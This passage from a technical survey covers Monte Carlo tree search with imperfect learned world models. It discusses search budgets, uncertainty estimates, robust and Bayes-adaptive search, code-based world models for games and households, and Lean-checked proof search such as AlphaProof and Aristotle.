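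What the tree branches on also affects whether a larger budget helps. *Plan-MCTS* (2026) tested web agents on a shopping site and on Reddit, and found that success rose steadily with the budget when the tree branched on plans, but barely rose when it branched on single actions. The paper attributes the difference to how few sequences of single actions lead to useful results.

### Unreliable scores and larger searches

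A larger search can be worthwhile even when the score is unreliable. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested JEPA-WM and DINO-WM with a planner that samples whole action sequences instead of growing a tree. They also ran the candidate sequences in the simulator to see which ones worked. A small search scored 320 sequences and a large one 9,000.

On the block-pushing task Push-T, JEPA-WM's plans succeeded in 12.5 percent of trials after the small search and 67.4 percent after the large one, when the agent followed each plan to the end without replanning. The large search did better with both models on all three tasks that Zhang and Li tested this way. But choosing the final plan by its score was no better than choosing at random. After a large search in a maze task, JEPA-WM's top-scoring candidate succeeded 75.7 percent of the time, compared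 with 76.9 percent for a random candidate from the last round. The score had helped the search find a group of mostly good plans but could not rank the plans within that group.

In the same maze, replanning after each step also raised the agent's success rate from 77.1 to 91.0 percent, because a real observation then replaced the model's prediction. A test that lets the agent replan can therefore hide errors that would cause a single long plan to fail.

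Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, looked for the smallest adequate planning budget in 16 combinations of model and task, again with planners that sample sequences. They compared smaller budgets with the full one on the same practice episodes and chose the first whose success rate was probably no more than two points lower. The chosen budgets averaged 30 percent of the full one. In new episodes, 14 of the 16 had success rates no more than two points below the full budget's.

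The right budget varied widely between models, even on the same task. For Reacher, where a simulated arm has to reach a target, the method chose 80 percent of the full budget for the LeWM model, which then succeeded as often as with the full search. INTACT, which starts its search from a learned proposal, succeeded in all episodes with 300 sequences but in only 85 percent with 9,000. The longer search may have moved INTACT away from a good first proposal towards plans that scored well only in the model.

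A small search can look better than a large one when it isn't. In a task with a cube, the PRISM planner solved 92 of 100 practice episodes with 600 sequences and 85 with 9,000. But the results differed in only 19 episodes, and the smaller search succeeded in 13 of those, a split that could easily happen by chance. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting performance against search size for each application before relying on a larger search. With a learned model, the plot should use results from the real environment, because the predicted score can keep rising after real performance starts to fall.

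## Keeping the search where the model is reliable

A program with a flawed model can still search usefully if it gives less weight to doubtful predictions. MuZero's policy prior and a one-step look-ahead both keep a search near the model's training data, but neither measures how much data supports a particular prediction.

### Missing data and chance

*Deep Exploration by Planning With Uncertainty in Deep Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Oren, 2022) uses a die to explain two reasons a prediction can be uncertain. Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, however many rolls they have seen. This is uncertainty from chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who has never rolled a particular die also doesn't know whether it is fair. This is uncertainty from lack of data, or epistemic uncertainty, and rolling the die reduces it. After 6 rolls, an estimate of the chance of a six is typically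 off by about 15 percentage points, and after 6,000 rolls by about half a point.

*PlanU* (2025), a version of MCTS for language models, stores the spread of returns for each action and not just the average. A wide spread can come from chance or from a lack of data, and only a lack of data is a sign that the search has left its training data. The search therefore also uses a separate measure of how new a state is.

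To estimate how much uncertainty comes from a lack of data, researchers often train several models on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. Suppose five models predict the chance that a door will open when a robot pushes it. If all five predict 50 percent, the uncertainty seems to come from chance. If they predict 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 percent, the average is the same, but the disagreement suggests that there is too little data to determine the answer. A single network doesn't allow this comparison, and Zidan and colleagues note that it tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs.

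### When all the models agree

Models with the same training data and design can make the same mistakes. For example, the output of a ReLU network trained on x² continues in a straight line beyond its data, so five such networks would give nearly the same wrong answers there.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related problem in Dreamer, a widely used world model that predicts hidden states. Disagreement among models reflected the uncertainty of a single step but not the error that built up over a long sequence. The predicted sequences drifted towards hidden states that the training data covered well, where the models agreed again even as the predictions moved further from what the real environment would do for the same actions.

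Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, therefore estimate doubt from the evidence for a transition and carry it along the path. The network outputs an amount of evidence S for each combination of state and action, and the doubt is

u = W / (W + S)

where W is a constant. With W = 2, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 1 percent and evidence of 2 gives 50 percent. A term in the training loss pushes S towards zero, so it should stay high only where recorded transitions support it. The trust in a step is roughly 1 − u, and the trust in a path is the product over its steps. Five steps with a trust of 0.9 each leave 0.59. A path that has passed through a doubtful step thus stays doubtful after it reaches a familiar state.

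In one test, this measure raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, while the spread of the model's own prediction gave no warning. In a navigation task, basing actions on trust reduced the steps to the goal from 362 to 190. These are small demonstrations without tree search. The evidence is also a network's output, so it too can be wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

### Epistemic MCTS

*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022; published at ICLR 2025) accounts for uncertainty from lack of data in the tree itself. The method changes all four phases of the search.

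1. **Expansion and evaluation.** For each new node, the program stores a variance for the predicted reward and another for the value estimate. The reward's variance can come from counting visits. In large environments, it can come from a network that learns to imitate a fixed random network and does so well only on inputs like those it has seen. Another network learns the variance of the value.
2. **Backup.** The program combines the variances on the way up: variance from this step on = variance of the reward + γ² × variance from the next step on. If the reward has a variance of 0.04, the new node's value has 0.25 and *γ* is 0.9, the result is 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.25 ≈ 0.24, a standard deviation of about 0.49.
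3. **Selection.** Each action's uncertainty σ is the average of the standard deviations from its simulations. The program adds β · σ(s, a) to the usual selection score, where the constant β sets how much uncertainty counts and in which direction.

The averaging in step 3 is deliberately pessimistic. Extra simulations don't shrink σ as they would if their errors were independent, because all the simulations use the same networks and their errors may not cancel.

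The search favours poorly known actions when β is positive and avoids them when β is negative. Suppose action A is familiar and action B is not. The table leaves out the ordinary exploration bonus.

| | Average result | σ | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 0 | Score with β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Plain MCTS chooses B, while a cautious program chooses A. A program looking for new data also chooses B, and would do so even if B's average were only 0.3.

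Oren and colleagues tested the method for exploration. In the game Deep Sea, an agent moves down a grid one row at a time, going left or right. The main reward is in the bottom right corner, and the agent loses a little reward on every step of the only path to it. On a 40 × 40 grid, random play would find the main reward about once in a trillion attempts. The table shows the average number of steps before a program first reached the main reward and the share of runs that succeeded.

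| | No uncertainty | Uncertainty without searching over it | Epistemic MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Never | 22,801 (91%) | 10,539 (94%) |
| MuZero | Never | 29,945 (57%) | 14,339 (100%) |

The middle column uses a network's direct estimate of the uncertainty, so the tree roughly halved the time by improving that estimate.

A second test was to write programs in Subleq, a language with a single instruction. The harder task was to copy the input to the output. Its known solution is a sequence of six memory addresses, one of about 17 million possible sequences of that length. AlphaZero needed far fewer attempts with Epistemic MCTS than without it, and fewer still when it judged novelty only by the program's effect on an example.

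Oren and colleagues recommend a negative β for fixed datasets but did not test one. Their theorem also assumes that the transitions are known. When a program learns the transitions, uncertainty about one state makes every later state on the path uncertain too. Oren and colleagues propose assigning the maximum uncertainty to the rest of a path after its first unfamiliar transition. MuZero succeeded in Deep Sea without this rule, but only with a reliable measure of novelty, which may be hard to obtain from hidden states.

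*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning text. It scores each reasoning step several times, switching off random parts of the scoring network each time, and treats the spread of scores as uncertainty. The search then divides its budget between rescoring existing steps and adding new ones. This addresses value errors rather than errors in predicting the next state, because the text after each added step is known exactly.

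### Learning where the model is wrong

An agent that acts in the real environment can compare its predictions with what happens. Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2023), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty*, train a network to predict the squared difference between the model's next state and the real one. They call this difference uncertainty, though it is really a measure of model error. Their search, UA-MCTS, uses it in all four phases:

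- **Selection** reduces the exploration bonus of uncertain actions. At the strictest setting, if two actions have uncertainties of 0 and 0.1, it multiplies their bonuses by 0.73 and 0.27.
- **Expansion** often deletes one of the new nodes, with a probability proportional to its uncertainty. At the strictest setting, it does so 99 percent of the time when any of the nodes is uncertain.
- **Evaluation** plays several random games from the new position and gives more weight to those with more certain transitions.
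- **Backup** gives more weight to results that come through more certain actions.

Kohankhaki and colleagues changed the rules of three simplified Atari games while the program kept planning with the old rules. In Space Invaders, the player could no longer shoot from five of ten positions. Ordinary MCTS scored 16.3 out of 24 when it planned with the old rules and 18.4 when it planned with the new ones. UA-MCTS scored 23.8 when it planned with the old rules but had exact information about where they were wrong.

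UA-MCTS did better than a search with the correct rules because the uncertain positions were also bad ones, where the player could not shoot. Avoiding them was good play regardless of the model, so this result overstates the general benefit of caution. UA-MCTS also beat ordinary MCTS with the old rules in Freeway and Breakout. In both games, it did worse when it had to learn where the model was wrong than when it was given exact information.

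Predicting the size of a model's error can be easier than correcting it. The size is a single number, while a state in Space Invaders contains 306 numbers. UA-MCTS was tested in a small grid world with two routes to the goal, one blocked by a wall missing from the model. A network without hidden layers learned the errors well enough for UA-MCTS to perform almost as well as a search with the true map. When a network of the same type learned to predict the next state instead, the agent never reached the goal. But the comparison favored UA-MCTS, which kept the mostly correct old model, while the other network had to learn every transition.

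UA-MCTS also reached the goal when the only open route crossed a cell that the model predicted incorrectly. That test used a lenient setting where expansion never deletes a node. At the strictest setting, the search might have removed the necessary step.

### Planning for the worst model

Robust search allows for model error by planning for the worst case within a chosen range. Dam and colleagues start from a simulator's probabilities and consider every set of probabilities within a fixed distance of them. During backup, they give each action its lowest value under any of these sets.

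Suppose action A leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0. Action B leads to states worth 0.78 and 0.72 with equal probability. On average, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.75. If a probability of 0.1 can move from the better outcome to the worse one, A falls to 0.7 but B falls only to 0.744, so a robust search chooses B.

Dam and colleagues prove that the error in the root's expected value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n after *n* simulations, the same rate as for standard MCTS. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, that a single action is strictly best at each node, and that the exploration constants meet certain conditions. A simple fixed policy supplies the values at the maximum depth. Most importantly, the search converges to the worst-case value within the chosen range,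 so the guarantee does not cover a real environment outside that range.

In one test, Frozen Lake, an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The programs planned with a slip rate of 0.3 and then acted on ice with other slip rates. The robust versions differ in how they measure the distance between probabilities.

| Search | Success at slip rate 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
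| Ordinary | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Robust, total variation | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Robust, chi-squared | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Robust, Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

The robust versions also did better than ordinary search when the rate assumed in planning was correct. An ordinary search with the right model and enough simulations should do at least as well, so much of the gap probably comes from search error rather than protection from a wrong model. A test with financial options shows the effect of a mismatch more clearly. When prices rose more often than assumed, the ordinary search's return fell from about 5 to almost 0, while the robust versions earned modest but steady returns.

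These experiments used simulators with one wrong probability, not models learned from recordings. The permitted deviation was also the same for every state and action, so the search allowed for the same amount of error in transitions that the data had never covered as in those it had covered thoroughly.

### Bayes-adaptive search for fixed datasets

Several models can fit a fixed dataset equally well but disagree outside it. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep all of them and track how much to believe each one. After every transition, the program multiplies the belief in each model by the probability that model assigned to the observed transition, then rescales the beliefs to sum to 1. If two models start at 0.5 each and assigned the transition probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the beliefs become 0.75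 and 0.25.

Each node in the tree holds a state and estimates of how likely each model is to be correct. The search draws its imagined transitions from the models in proportion to these estimates, and updates the estimates as it goes. Before a search starts, the program also updates them on a real recorded sequence. This weighting produced more accurate predictions than equal weighting on 10 of 12 standard datasets of simulated robots.

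Better weighting of the models cannot help where all of them are wrong, so Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty from each reward, proportional to how much the models disagree about the action's value. Removing the penalty lowered the average score. In one version of the program, the penalty's weight ranged from 0.5 to 100 across the datasets, so the right amount of caution depended heavily on the task. The penalty also does not address errors on which all the models agree. Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem concerns the optimal value inside the penalised model, not the value in the real environment.

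The search runs only during training, on a tenth of the states with 50 simulations each, and the trained policy then acts without it. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the program averaged 80.3 across the 12 datasets, compared with 76.5 for the best rival. A MuZero variant adapted to fixed data did much worse.

Chen and colleagues also trained controllers for a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The average score, where 0 would be perfect, was −71.0 for a conventional method that treats the models equally, −28.0 with updated beliefs, and −20.6 with tree search as well. Most of the gain came from updating the beliefs. The gain from search is less certain, because each task had only three runs and their results differed widely. The reactor in these tests was itself a learned model, trained on data from a real tokamak.

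### Predicting only relevant actions

A language model may predict the results of most possible actions poorly but those of the few that matter well enough. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) first have a language model list actions that should work in the current state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. The search then uses the model to predict the results of only these actions. They call this a partial world model.

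In a simulated task, a robot arm had to move blocks close together. With three blocks and at most four simulations, a search over all actions never found a reward, and the robot did not finish within ten steps. With the partial model, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. When a program supplied a correct list of actions, the robot finished in two steps. Reward was also higher with the partial model for five blocks (1.56 against 0.79) and seven blocks (0.21 against −0.84).

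Each result comes from four runs. The results do not show how much of the benefit comes from fewer branches and how much from more accurate predictions, since removing an impossible action both reduces branching and improves accuracy. The language model can still mispredict the outcome of an action it correctly lists.

Limiting the search to a short list of actions can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If a task requires one specific sequence of five actions, random guessing takes an average of 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts with 20 actions to choose from, and 4⁵ = 1,024 with four. But if the list omits a necessary action, the search will never succeed. In a test with a perfect simulator, errors in the list caused complete failures.

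Khetarpal and colleagues propose giving the unlisted actions a small probability. An adaptive version of this correction needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best fixed probability, where L is the length of the sequence and e is about 2.72. For a sequence of five actions, that factor is about 35, so the 1,024 attempts could become about 36,000, still far fewer than 3.2 million. This is a theoretical result for random guessing, and the block experiments did not test the correction.

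### The cost of caution

All these methods can reject a good plan because it is new, and so can taking the lowest of several value estimates. In the earlier example, the cautious program chooses A, estimated at 0.6, over B, estimated at 0.7. If both estimates are right, it loses 0.1 every time it faces this choice. If it never tries B, it also collects no data that could change its choice.

Trying B once could reveal its true value. Suppose it does, and the program will face the same choice 100 times. If B is worth 0.7, the program gains 10 in total by switching to it. If B is worth only 0.2, the program loses 0.4 on the trial. Exploration is then worthwhile even if B is probably overrated. Hansen and Wang's warning signals help with this exploration by directing data collection to the places where the model seems least reliable.

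Collecting more data works best when the uncertainty comes from missing examples, the agent can try the action safely, and what it learns will be useful again. More data will not make a fair die predictable, and it may not correct a model that is too simple to represent the environment. A program with a fixed dataset cannot collect any more. A controller for a real fusion reactor may not be able to risk a failed trial, so it needs a way to check B without trying it.

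## Checking search steps with rules, programs and proofs

In some domains, an exact procedure can compute the result of an action without anyone taking it, so a learned system only has to propose actions. This is a kind of grounding, which means making a search step depend on something outside the learned model that people can check. AlphaZero's search works this way because its programmers supplied the rules of each game. When nobody has supplied the rules, a language model can write them as a program. In mathematics, a proof checker can test every step of an argument.

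### World models written as code

RAP queries a language model for the result of every action, so it can make a new mistake at every node. Alternatively, the language model can write a program once, before the search starts, that predicts these results. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a language model that writes the world model from one that serves as the world model. A person can test the program and correct a mistake in one place. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024) found such programs ten thousand to a million times faster than querying a language model for each prediction.

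Their method, GIF-MCTS, uses tree search twice. The first search looks for a good program, starting from a description of the task and, in most cases, ten recorded attempts of up to 100 steps. Each node holds the opening lines of a program together with one complete version that can run. The search has three kinds of action:

- **Generate** keeps the opening lines and has the language model write a new continuation.
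- **Improve** shows the language model a transition that the program predicted wrongly and requests a correction.
- **Fix** shows it the error message from a program that crashed.

A node's value is its program's accuracy on the recorded transitions, averaged equally over predictions of the next state, the reward and whether the attempt is over. The second search then plans with the best program found. It uses ordinary MCTS when the task has a fixed list of actions, and a planner that samples action sequences when the actions are continuous.

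The table shows results with GPT-4 Turbo. A planning score of 0 means the planner does as well as random actions, and 1 means it does as well as the same planner using the real environment. The first two rows are averages over 18 tasks. The other two are for a small game in which the player has to work out from a manual which item defeats which monster.

| Task | Accuracy of the program | Planning score |
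|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | 91% | 0.81 |
| Continuous actions | 40% | 0.26 |
| Monster game, 10 calls to the language model | 71% | 0.31 |
| Monster game, 50 calls | 100% | 1.00 |

Planning performance lagged behind prediction accuracy except where the program was perfect. Dainese and colleagues attribute this largely to final states, which are rare in the recordings. Suppose a recording of 100 steps ends with the only reward. A program that misses both the reward and the ending gets two of the three predictions for the last step wrong. Its accuracy is still 99.3 percent, but a planner that uses it will find no reward.

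### Playing games from their written rules

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied the same idea to two-player games at Google DeepMind. Their system prepares for a new game as follows:

1. It plays five games with random moves and records every state, move and reward.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the recordings and the written rules. It writes Python functions for the legal moves, the next state, the rewards and the end of the game.
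3. Automatic tests compare the program with every recorded transition. When a test fails, the error goes back to Gemini, which revises the program. This continues until every test passes or Gemini has had 500 calls.
4. MCTS runs on the finished program, with 1,000 simulations per move.

One opponent was Gemini itself, which received the same rules and recordings and chose its moves directly. Another was MCTS with the real game code. The table covers the five games without hidden information, with 200 matches against each opponent. Two of the five games, an enlarged tic-tac-toe and a small chess variant, were new, so Gemini could not have seen their code in training. Accuracy was measured on transitions that the program had not been tested on before.

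| Game | Accuracy | Wins against Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins and losses against search with the real rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200 | 200 | 15 and 185 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200 | 3 | 97 and 103 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Enlarged tic-tac-toe | 100% | 182 | 0 | 125 and 75 |
| Chess variant | 100% | 200 | 189 | 67 and 60 |

Gemini forfeited when it tried an illegal move or gave no valid move in time. The arena did not list the legal moves, so the forfeits show how hard it is to follow rules without a program that enforces them, but they are weak evidence about strategy. Connect Four and the enlarged tic-tac-toe are better evidence that search on the program beats direct play, because almost none of the wins in those games were forfeits.

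Lehrach and colleagues say their system plays about as well as search with the real rules in all of these games. That fits four of the five rows, but in backgammon the system lost 185 of 200 games. Backgammon was also the only game whose program made errors on the new transitions. It was wrong on fewer than one in a thousand, and the results do not establish that these errors caused the losses.

Games with hidden information were harder because the program also has to infer what the player cannot see. In the new card game Hand of War, the program passed every test on the recorded games but predicted only about 98 percent of new transitions correctly. In gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase, it still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 calls. The player using this program beat Gemini at gin rummy, but almost always because Gemini forfeited, and it forfeited 94 percent of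 its own games against a player that searched with the real rules. Across all ten games, the system matched or beat Gemini in nine.

### TESS: rules for a household

A household simulator can contain hundreds of objects but has only a few dozen types of action, and opening a fridge has much the same effect as opening a cabinet. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to keep the rules short. For each type of action, a language model writes two Python functions, one that checks whether the action is possible in the current state and one that updates the description of the state. For picking something up, the first might require a free hand, and the second might record that the hand is now full. A correct function records this every time, whereas the language model in RAP can omit it from any single prediction.

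The language model also turns the instruction into a list of conditions (such as "the mug is in the fridge"), suggests where to look for missing objects, and removes pointless actions from the search. TESS searches with A*, an older method than MCTS. A* always extends the plan with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. TESS estimates three remaining steps for each unmet condition, so a plan of four steps with two unmet conditions scores 10.

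With GPT-4.1 models, TESS completed 85.1 percent of familiar kinds of tasks and 71.4 percent of tasks with unfamiliar objects. Reflexion, in which a language model chooses each action and reflects on its failures, completed 59.0 and 36.0 percent. In ALFWorld, TESS completed 96.4 percent of tasks in familiar rooms and 98.5 percent in new ones.

The written rules do not account for all of this. In a separate comparison using the same rules, replacing A* with a search that tries the shortest plans first lowered success from 78.5 to 64.4 percent. Giving TESS a perfect list of conditions raised its success rate only from 80 to 82 percent, so most remaining failures had other causes, such as objects it did not find, wrong functions or searches that ran out of steps. TESS also assumes that actions have no random effects and that nothing changes on its own, which suits a simulator better than an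 occupied home.

### One missing rule

A program can pass every test against recorded games and still lack a rule that never came up in them. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured how harmful this can be. The experiment used the chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general, and added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. Without this rule, such a game is a draw.

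Random players rarely get that far with unequal armies, so the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5 percent. It decided about half of the games between programs that search. If a rule decides a random game with probability *r*, the chance that it never comes up in *N* recorded games is

(1 − r)ᴺ

The expected harm is this multiplied by how much omitting the rule lowers the score in play. Aguilar Martín measured that drop with two hand-written programs that were identical except that one omitted the rule. Each played 2,400 games against a search with the real rules, with draws counted as half a win. The complete program scored 49.5 percent and the incomplete one 40.4 percent, a difference of 9.1 points.

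| Recorded random games | Chance that the rule never comes up | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 8.0 points |
| 40 | 36% | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.05 points |

Aguilar Martín then had the language model GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from a description that left the rule out. Nine passed every test, and in all nine cases the rule had never come up in the recorded games. These nine scored 34.5 percent in play, somewhat worse than the hand-written program, probably because they had other small flaws. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1 percent.

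The flawed program predicts every board correctly. Its only errors are about who has won, which make the reward wrong. It was right about more than 98 percent of the states its search visited, so its average accuracy over those states would hardly have revealed the problem.

More recordings make the tests more likely to catch the omission, but catching it did not lead to a repair. In the ten cases where the rule had come up, none of the programs passed. The language model translated the rules it was given but did not infer the missing one from the failed tests, or even from examples chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín tested only models from the GPT-5 family, and a stronger model might do better.

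Testing on different positions helps more. Aguilar Martín built another game, Beacon, in which a program wrongly infers hidden information in a situation that only skilled players reach. A test on 2,000 random games found no mismatch in 8,156 checks, and the program then lost every game it played. When one of the 2,000 games came from a trusted planner, the test found four mismatches and rejected the program. A designer without correct rules would have to get such games from real play. A test can cover every position in a very small game. Aguilar Martín checked a program for tic-tac-toe on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no errors that would affect a search.

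### Lean and the search for proofs

In mathematics, the rules are complete and already exist as software. People and programs write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small central part, the kernel, checks them. A state in a proof search is a list of known facts and remaining goals. An action is a tactic, a short command that changes this list. Suppose the task is to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

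1. The tactic `intro h` assumes that P and Q are true and names this fact *h*. The goal is now "Q and P".
2. `constructor` splits the goal into two, Q and P.
3. `exact h.2` proves the first, because the second part of *h* is Q.
4. `exact h.1` proves the other. No goals remain, so the proof is finished.

If a network proposes `exact h.1` in step 3, Lean returns an error because `h.1` proves P and the goal is Q. The search then discards the tactic. Lean, not the network, generates every state in the tree, so none of them are fabricated.

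KataGo was vulnerable even though it searches with the exact rules of Go, because it has to choose moves using value estimates long before a game is over. A proof search does not have to act until it has finished, and it succeeds only when no goals remain. An overrated branch can therefore use up the entire search budget, but it cannot produce a false proof.

The tree is also unusual in that any one successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but when a tactic splits a goal into parts, the search has to prove all of them.

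### AlphaProof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, adapted AlphaZero to Lean. In their program, AlphaProof, a network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The selection rule has the same form as AlphaZero's, with

Q(s, a) = γ^(−V(s, a) − 1)

where −V is the estimated number of tactics still needed. With *γ* at 0.9, a goal one tactic away from its proof scores 1, and a goal five tactics away scores about 0.66. When a tactic has split a goal into parts, the search uses 1 − Q instead, so it works on the hardest part first. If that part fails, work on the easier ones was wasted anyway.

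A tactic can be almost any text, so AlphaProof samples a handful at each new node, discards those that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state. It samples more at nodes that the search visits often. Because Lean's results are exact, AlphaProof can grow a single tree until it finds a proof, finds a disproof or runs out of budget, without having to commit to a first step and observe the result.

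Training required far more problems than people had written in Lean. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from its successes. A wrong translation did little harm because it was still a valid exercise.

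The table shows the share of problems solved in two collections not used for training, one from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) and one from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates. The computation figures are for a single Google AI chip. In the last two rows, AlphaProof also trained on variants of the problem it was trying to solve, such as simpler or more general versions.

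| Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The longer search did better on both collections, with no sign of the decline that MuZero showed in Ms. Pac-Man. But 360 times as much searching solved only about 11 more problems per hundred, and training on variants produced a larger gain.

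At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, while human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. For problems that required finding an answer before proving it, Gemini generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

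During the search, AlphaProof's software fills unfinished goals with a placeholder that Lean accepts as true. A mistake in handling the placeholder could cause the software to accept an invalid proof. The standard version of Lean therefore rechecks every finished proof, and another command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

### Aristotle

A year later, a program from the company Harmonic solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. *Aristotle* (2025) describes it as a Monte Carlo search over a graph, because two routes that lead to the same Lean state share a node. The search can also try to prove the opposite of a goal, which lets it abandon goals that are false. The program's network has more than 200 billion parameters.

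A second component plans in ordinary language. A language model writes an informal proof, breaks it into short lemmas (intermediate results) and translates these into Lean. The search tries to prove each lemma. If the theorem is still unproved, the language model receives a list of the proved lemmas and revises the rest.

The informal proofs can be wrong, and Lean exposed some of their mistakes. In one problem about sequences of numbers, an informal proof used "decreasing" in three senses: falling at every step, never rising, and falling at some point. The argument did not hold for all three. Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired the argument while translating it into Lean.

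Tree search was not essential to this result. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also reached gold-medal level with proofs in Lean, but it writes a whole proof and then revises it using Lean's error messages. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level with proofs in ordinary language, which human judges had to grade. *Aristotle* and Seed-Prover both use Lean's feedback and lemmas, so their results are better evidence for the usefulness of the checker than for that of any particular search method.

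### Proofs too long for a referee

The checker becomes more valuable as proofs get longer. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any human referee to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

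A month earlier, "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the checked version in 24 days, and the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Both cases show that a checker is useful regardless of the method that produced the proofs.

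### Code that runs

Most reasoning is not written in Lean, and some systems use a weaker check. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran MCTS over solutions to mathematics problems in which each step combines an explanation with Python code, and kept a step only if its code ran. According to *(논문 요약) rStar-Math*, a Korean summary of the method, early rounds of training scored steps by whether the solutions containing them reached the right final answer. Later rounds used a network trained to prefer steps from correct solutions.

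*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that after four rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 90.0 percent of the problems in MATH, a standard collection, and 53.3 percent on the AIME. Running the code catches crashes and avoids slips in arithmetic, but it does not show that the calculation was the right one, so the survey's description of the reasoning steps as "verified through code execution" is too strong.

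Suppose a step simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. Code that does this runs without an error and returns 1/4, which is correct, so the step passes both checks. Applied to 12/24, the same code crosses out the twos and again returns 1/4, although the answer is 1/2. Similarly, RAP reached correct answers on PrOntoQA with faulty proofs. Scoring a step across many solutions and problems makes a faulty step less likely to pass, but the check is still statistical. Lean would reject the step even for 16/64, because no rule of arithmetic allows crossing out digits this way.

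### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Translating "subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 gives the same number" with this subtraction produces a false statement, because 0 becomes 1. A worse mistake is to accidentally assume that a natural number is below zero. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows from the assumption, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

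Such mistakes are common in automatic translation. Hubert and colleagues had experts grade their system's translations of 50 representative IMO problems, and 60 percent were right on the first attempt. The rate was 81 percent in algebra but only 33 percent in combinatorics, where problems often describe games or arrangements of objects. For the competitions, people translated the problems by hand for both AlphaProof and Aristotle.

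Human experts make these mistakes too. Aristotle tried exercises from a real analysis textbook that the mathematician Terence Tao had prepared in Lean. It disproved four of them as written and found an assumption in two others that the proof did not need. A failed or surprisingly easy proof can reveal a bad statement, but somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Programs that serve as world models have the same weakness. The program without the tiebreak rule followed its description exactly, but the description was incomplete. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models (2026)* claims that MCTS will work immediately only on programs that are semantically correct, meaning that they implement the intended game.

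### Which branch to explore

A checker also does not guide the search toward useful steps. Lean will accept a tactic that rewrites *x* as *x* + 0, and another that reverses it, as often as the search proposes them, although neither brings the proof closer to completion. To avoid such steps, the search has to rely on the network's suggestions and value estimates, which can be as poor as in any other tree search. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the IMO problems in number theory but only 20.3 percent in combinatorics, although Lean checked the steps equally well in both.

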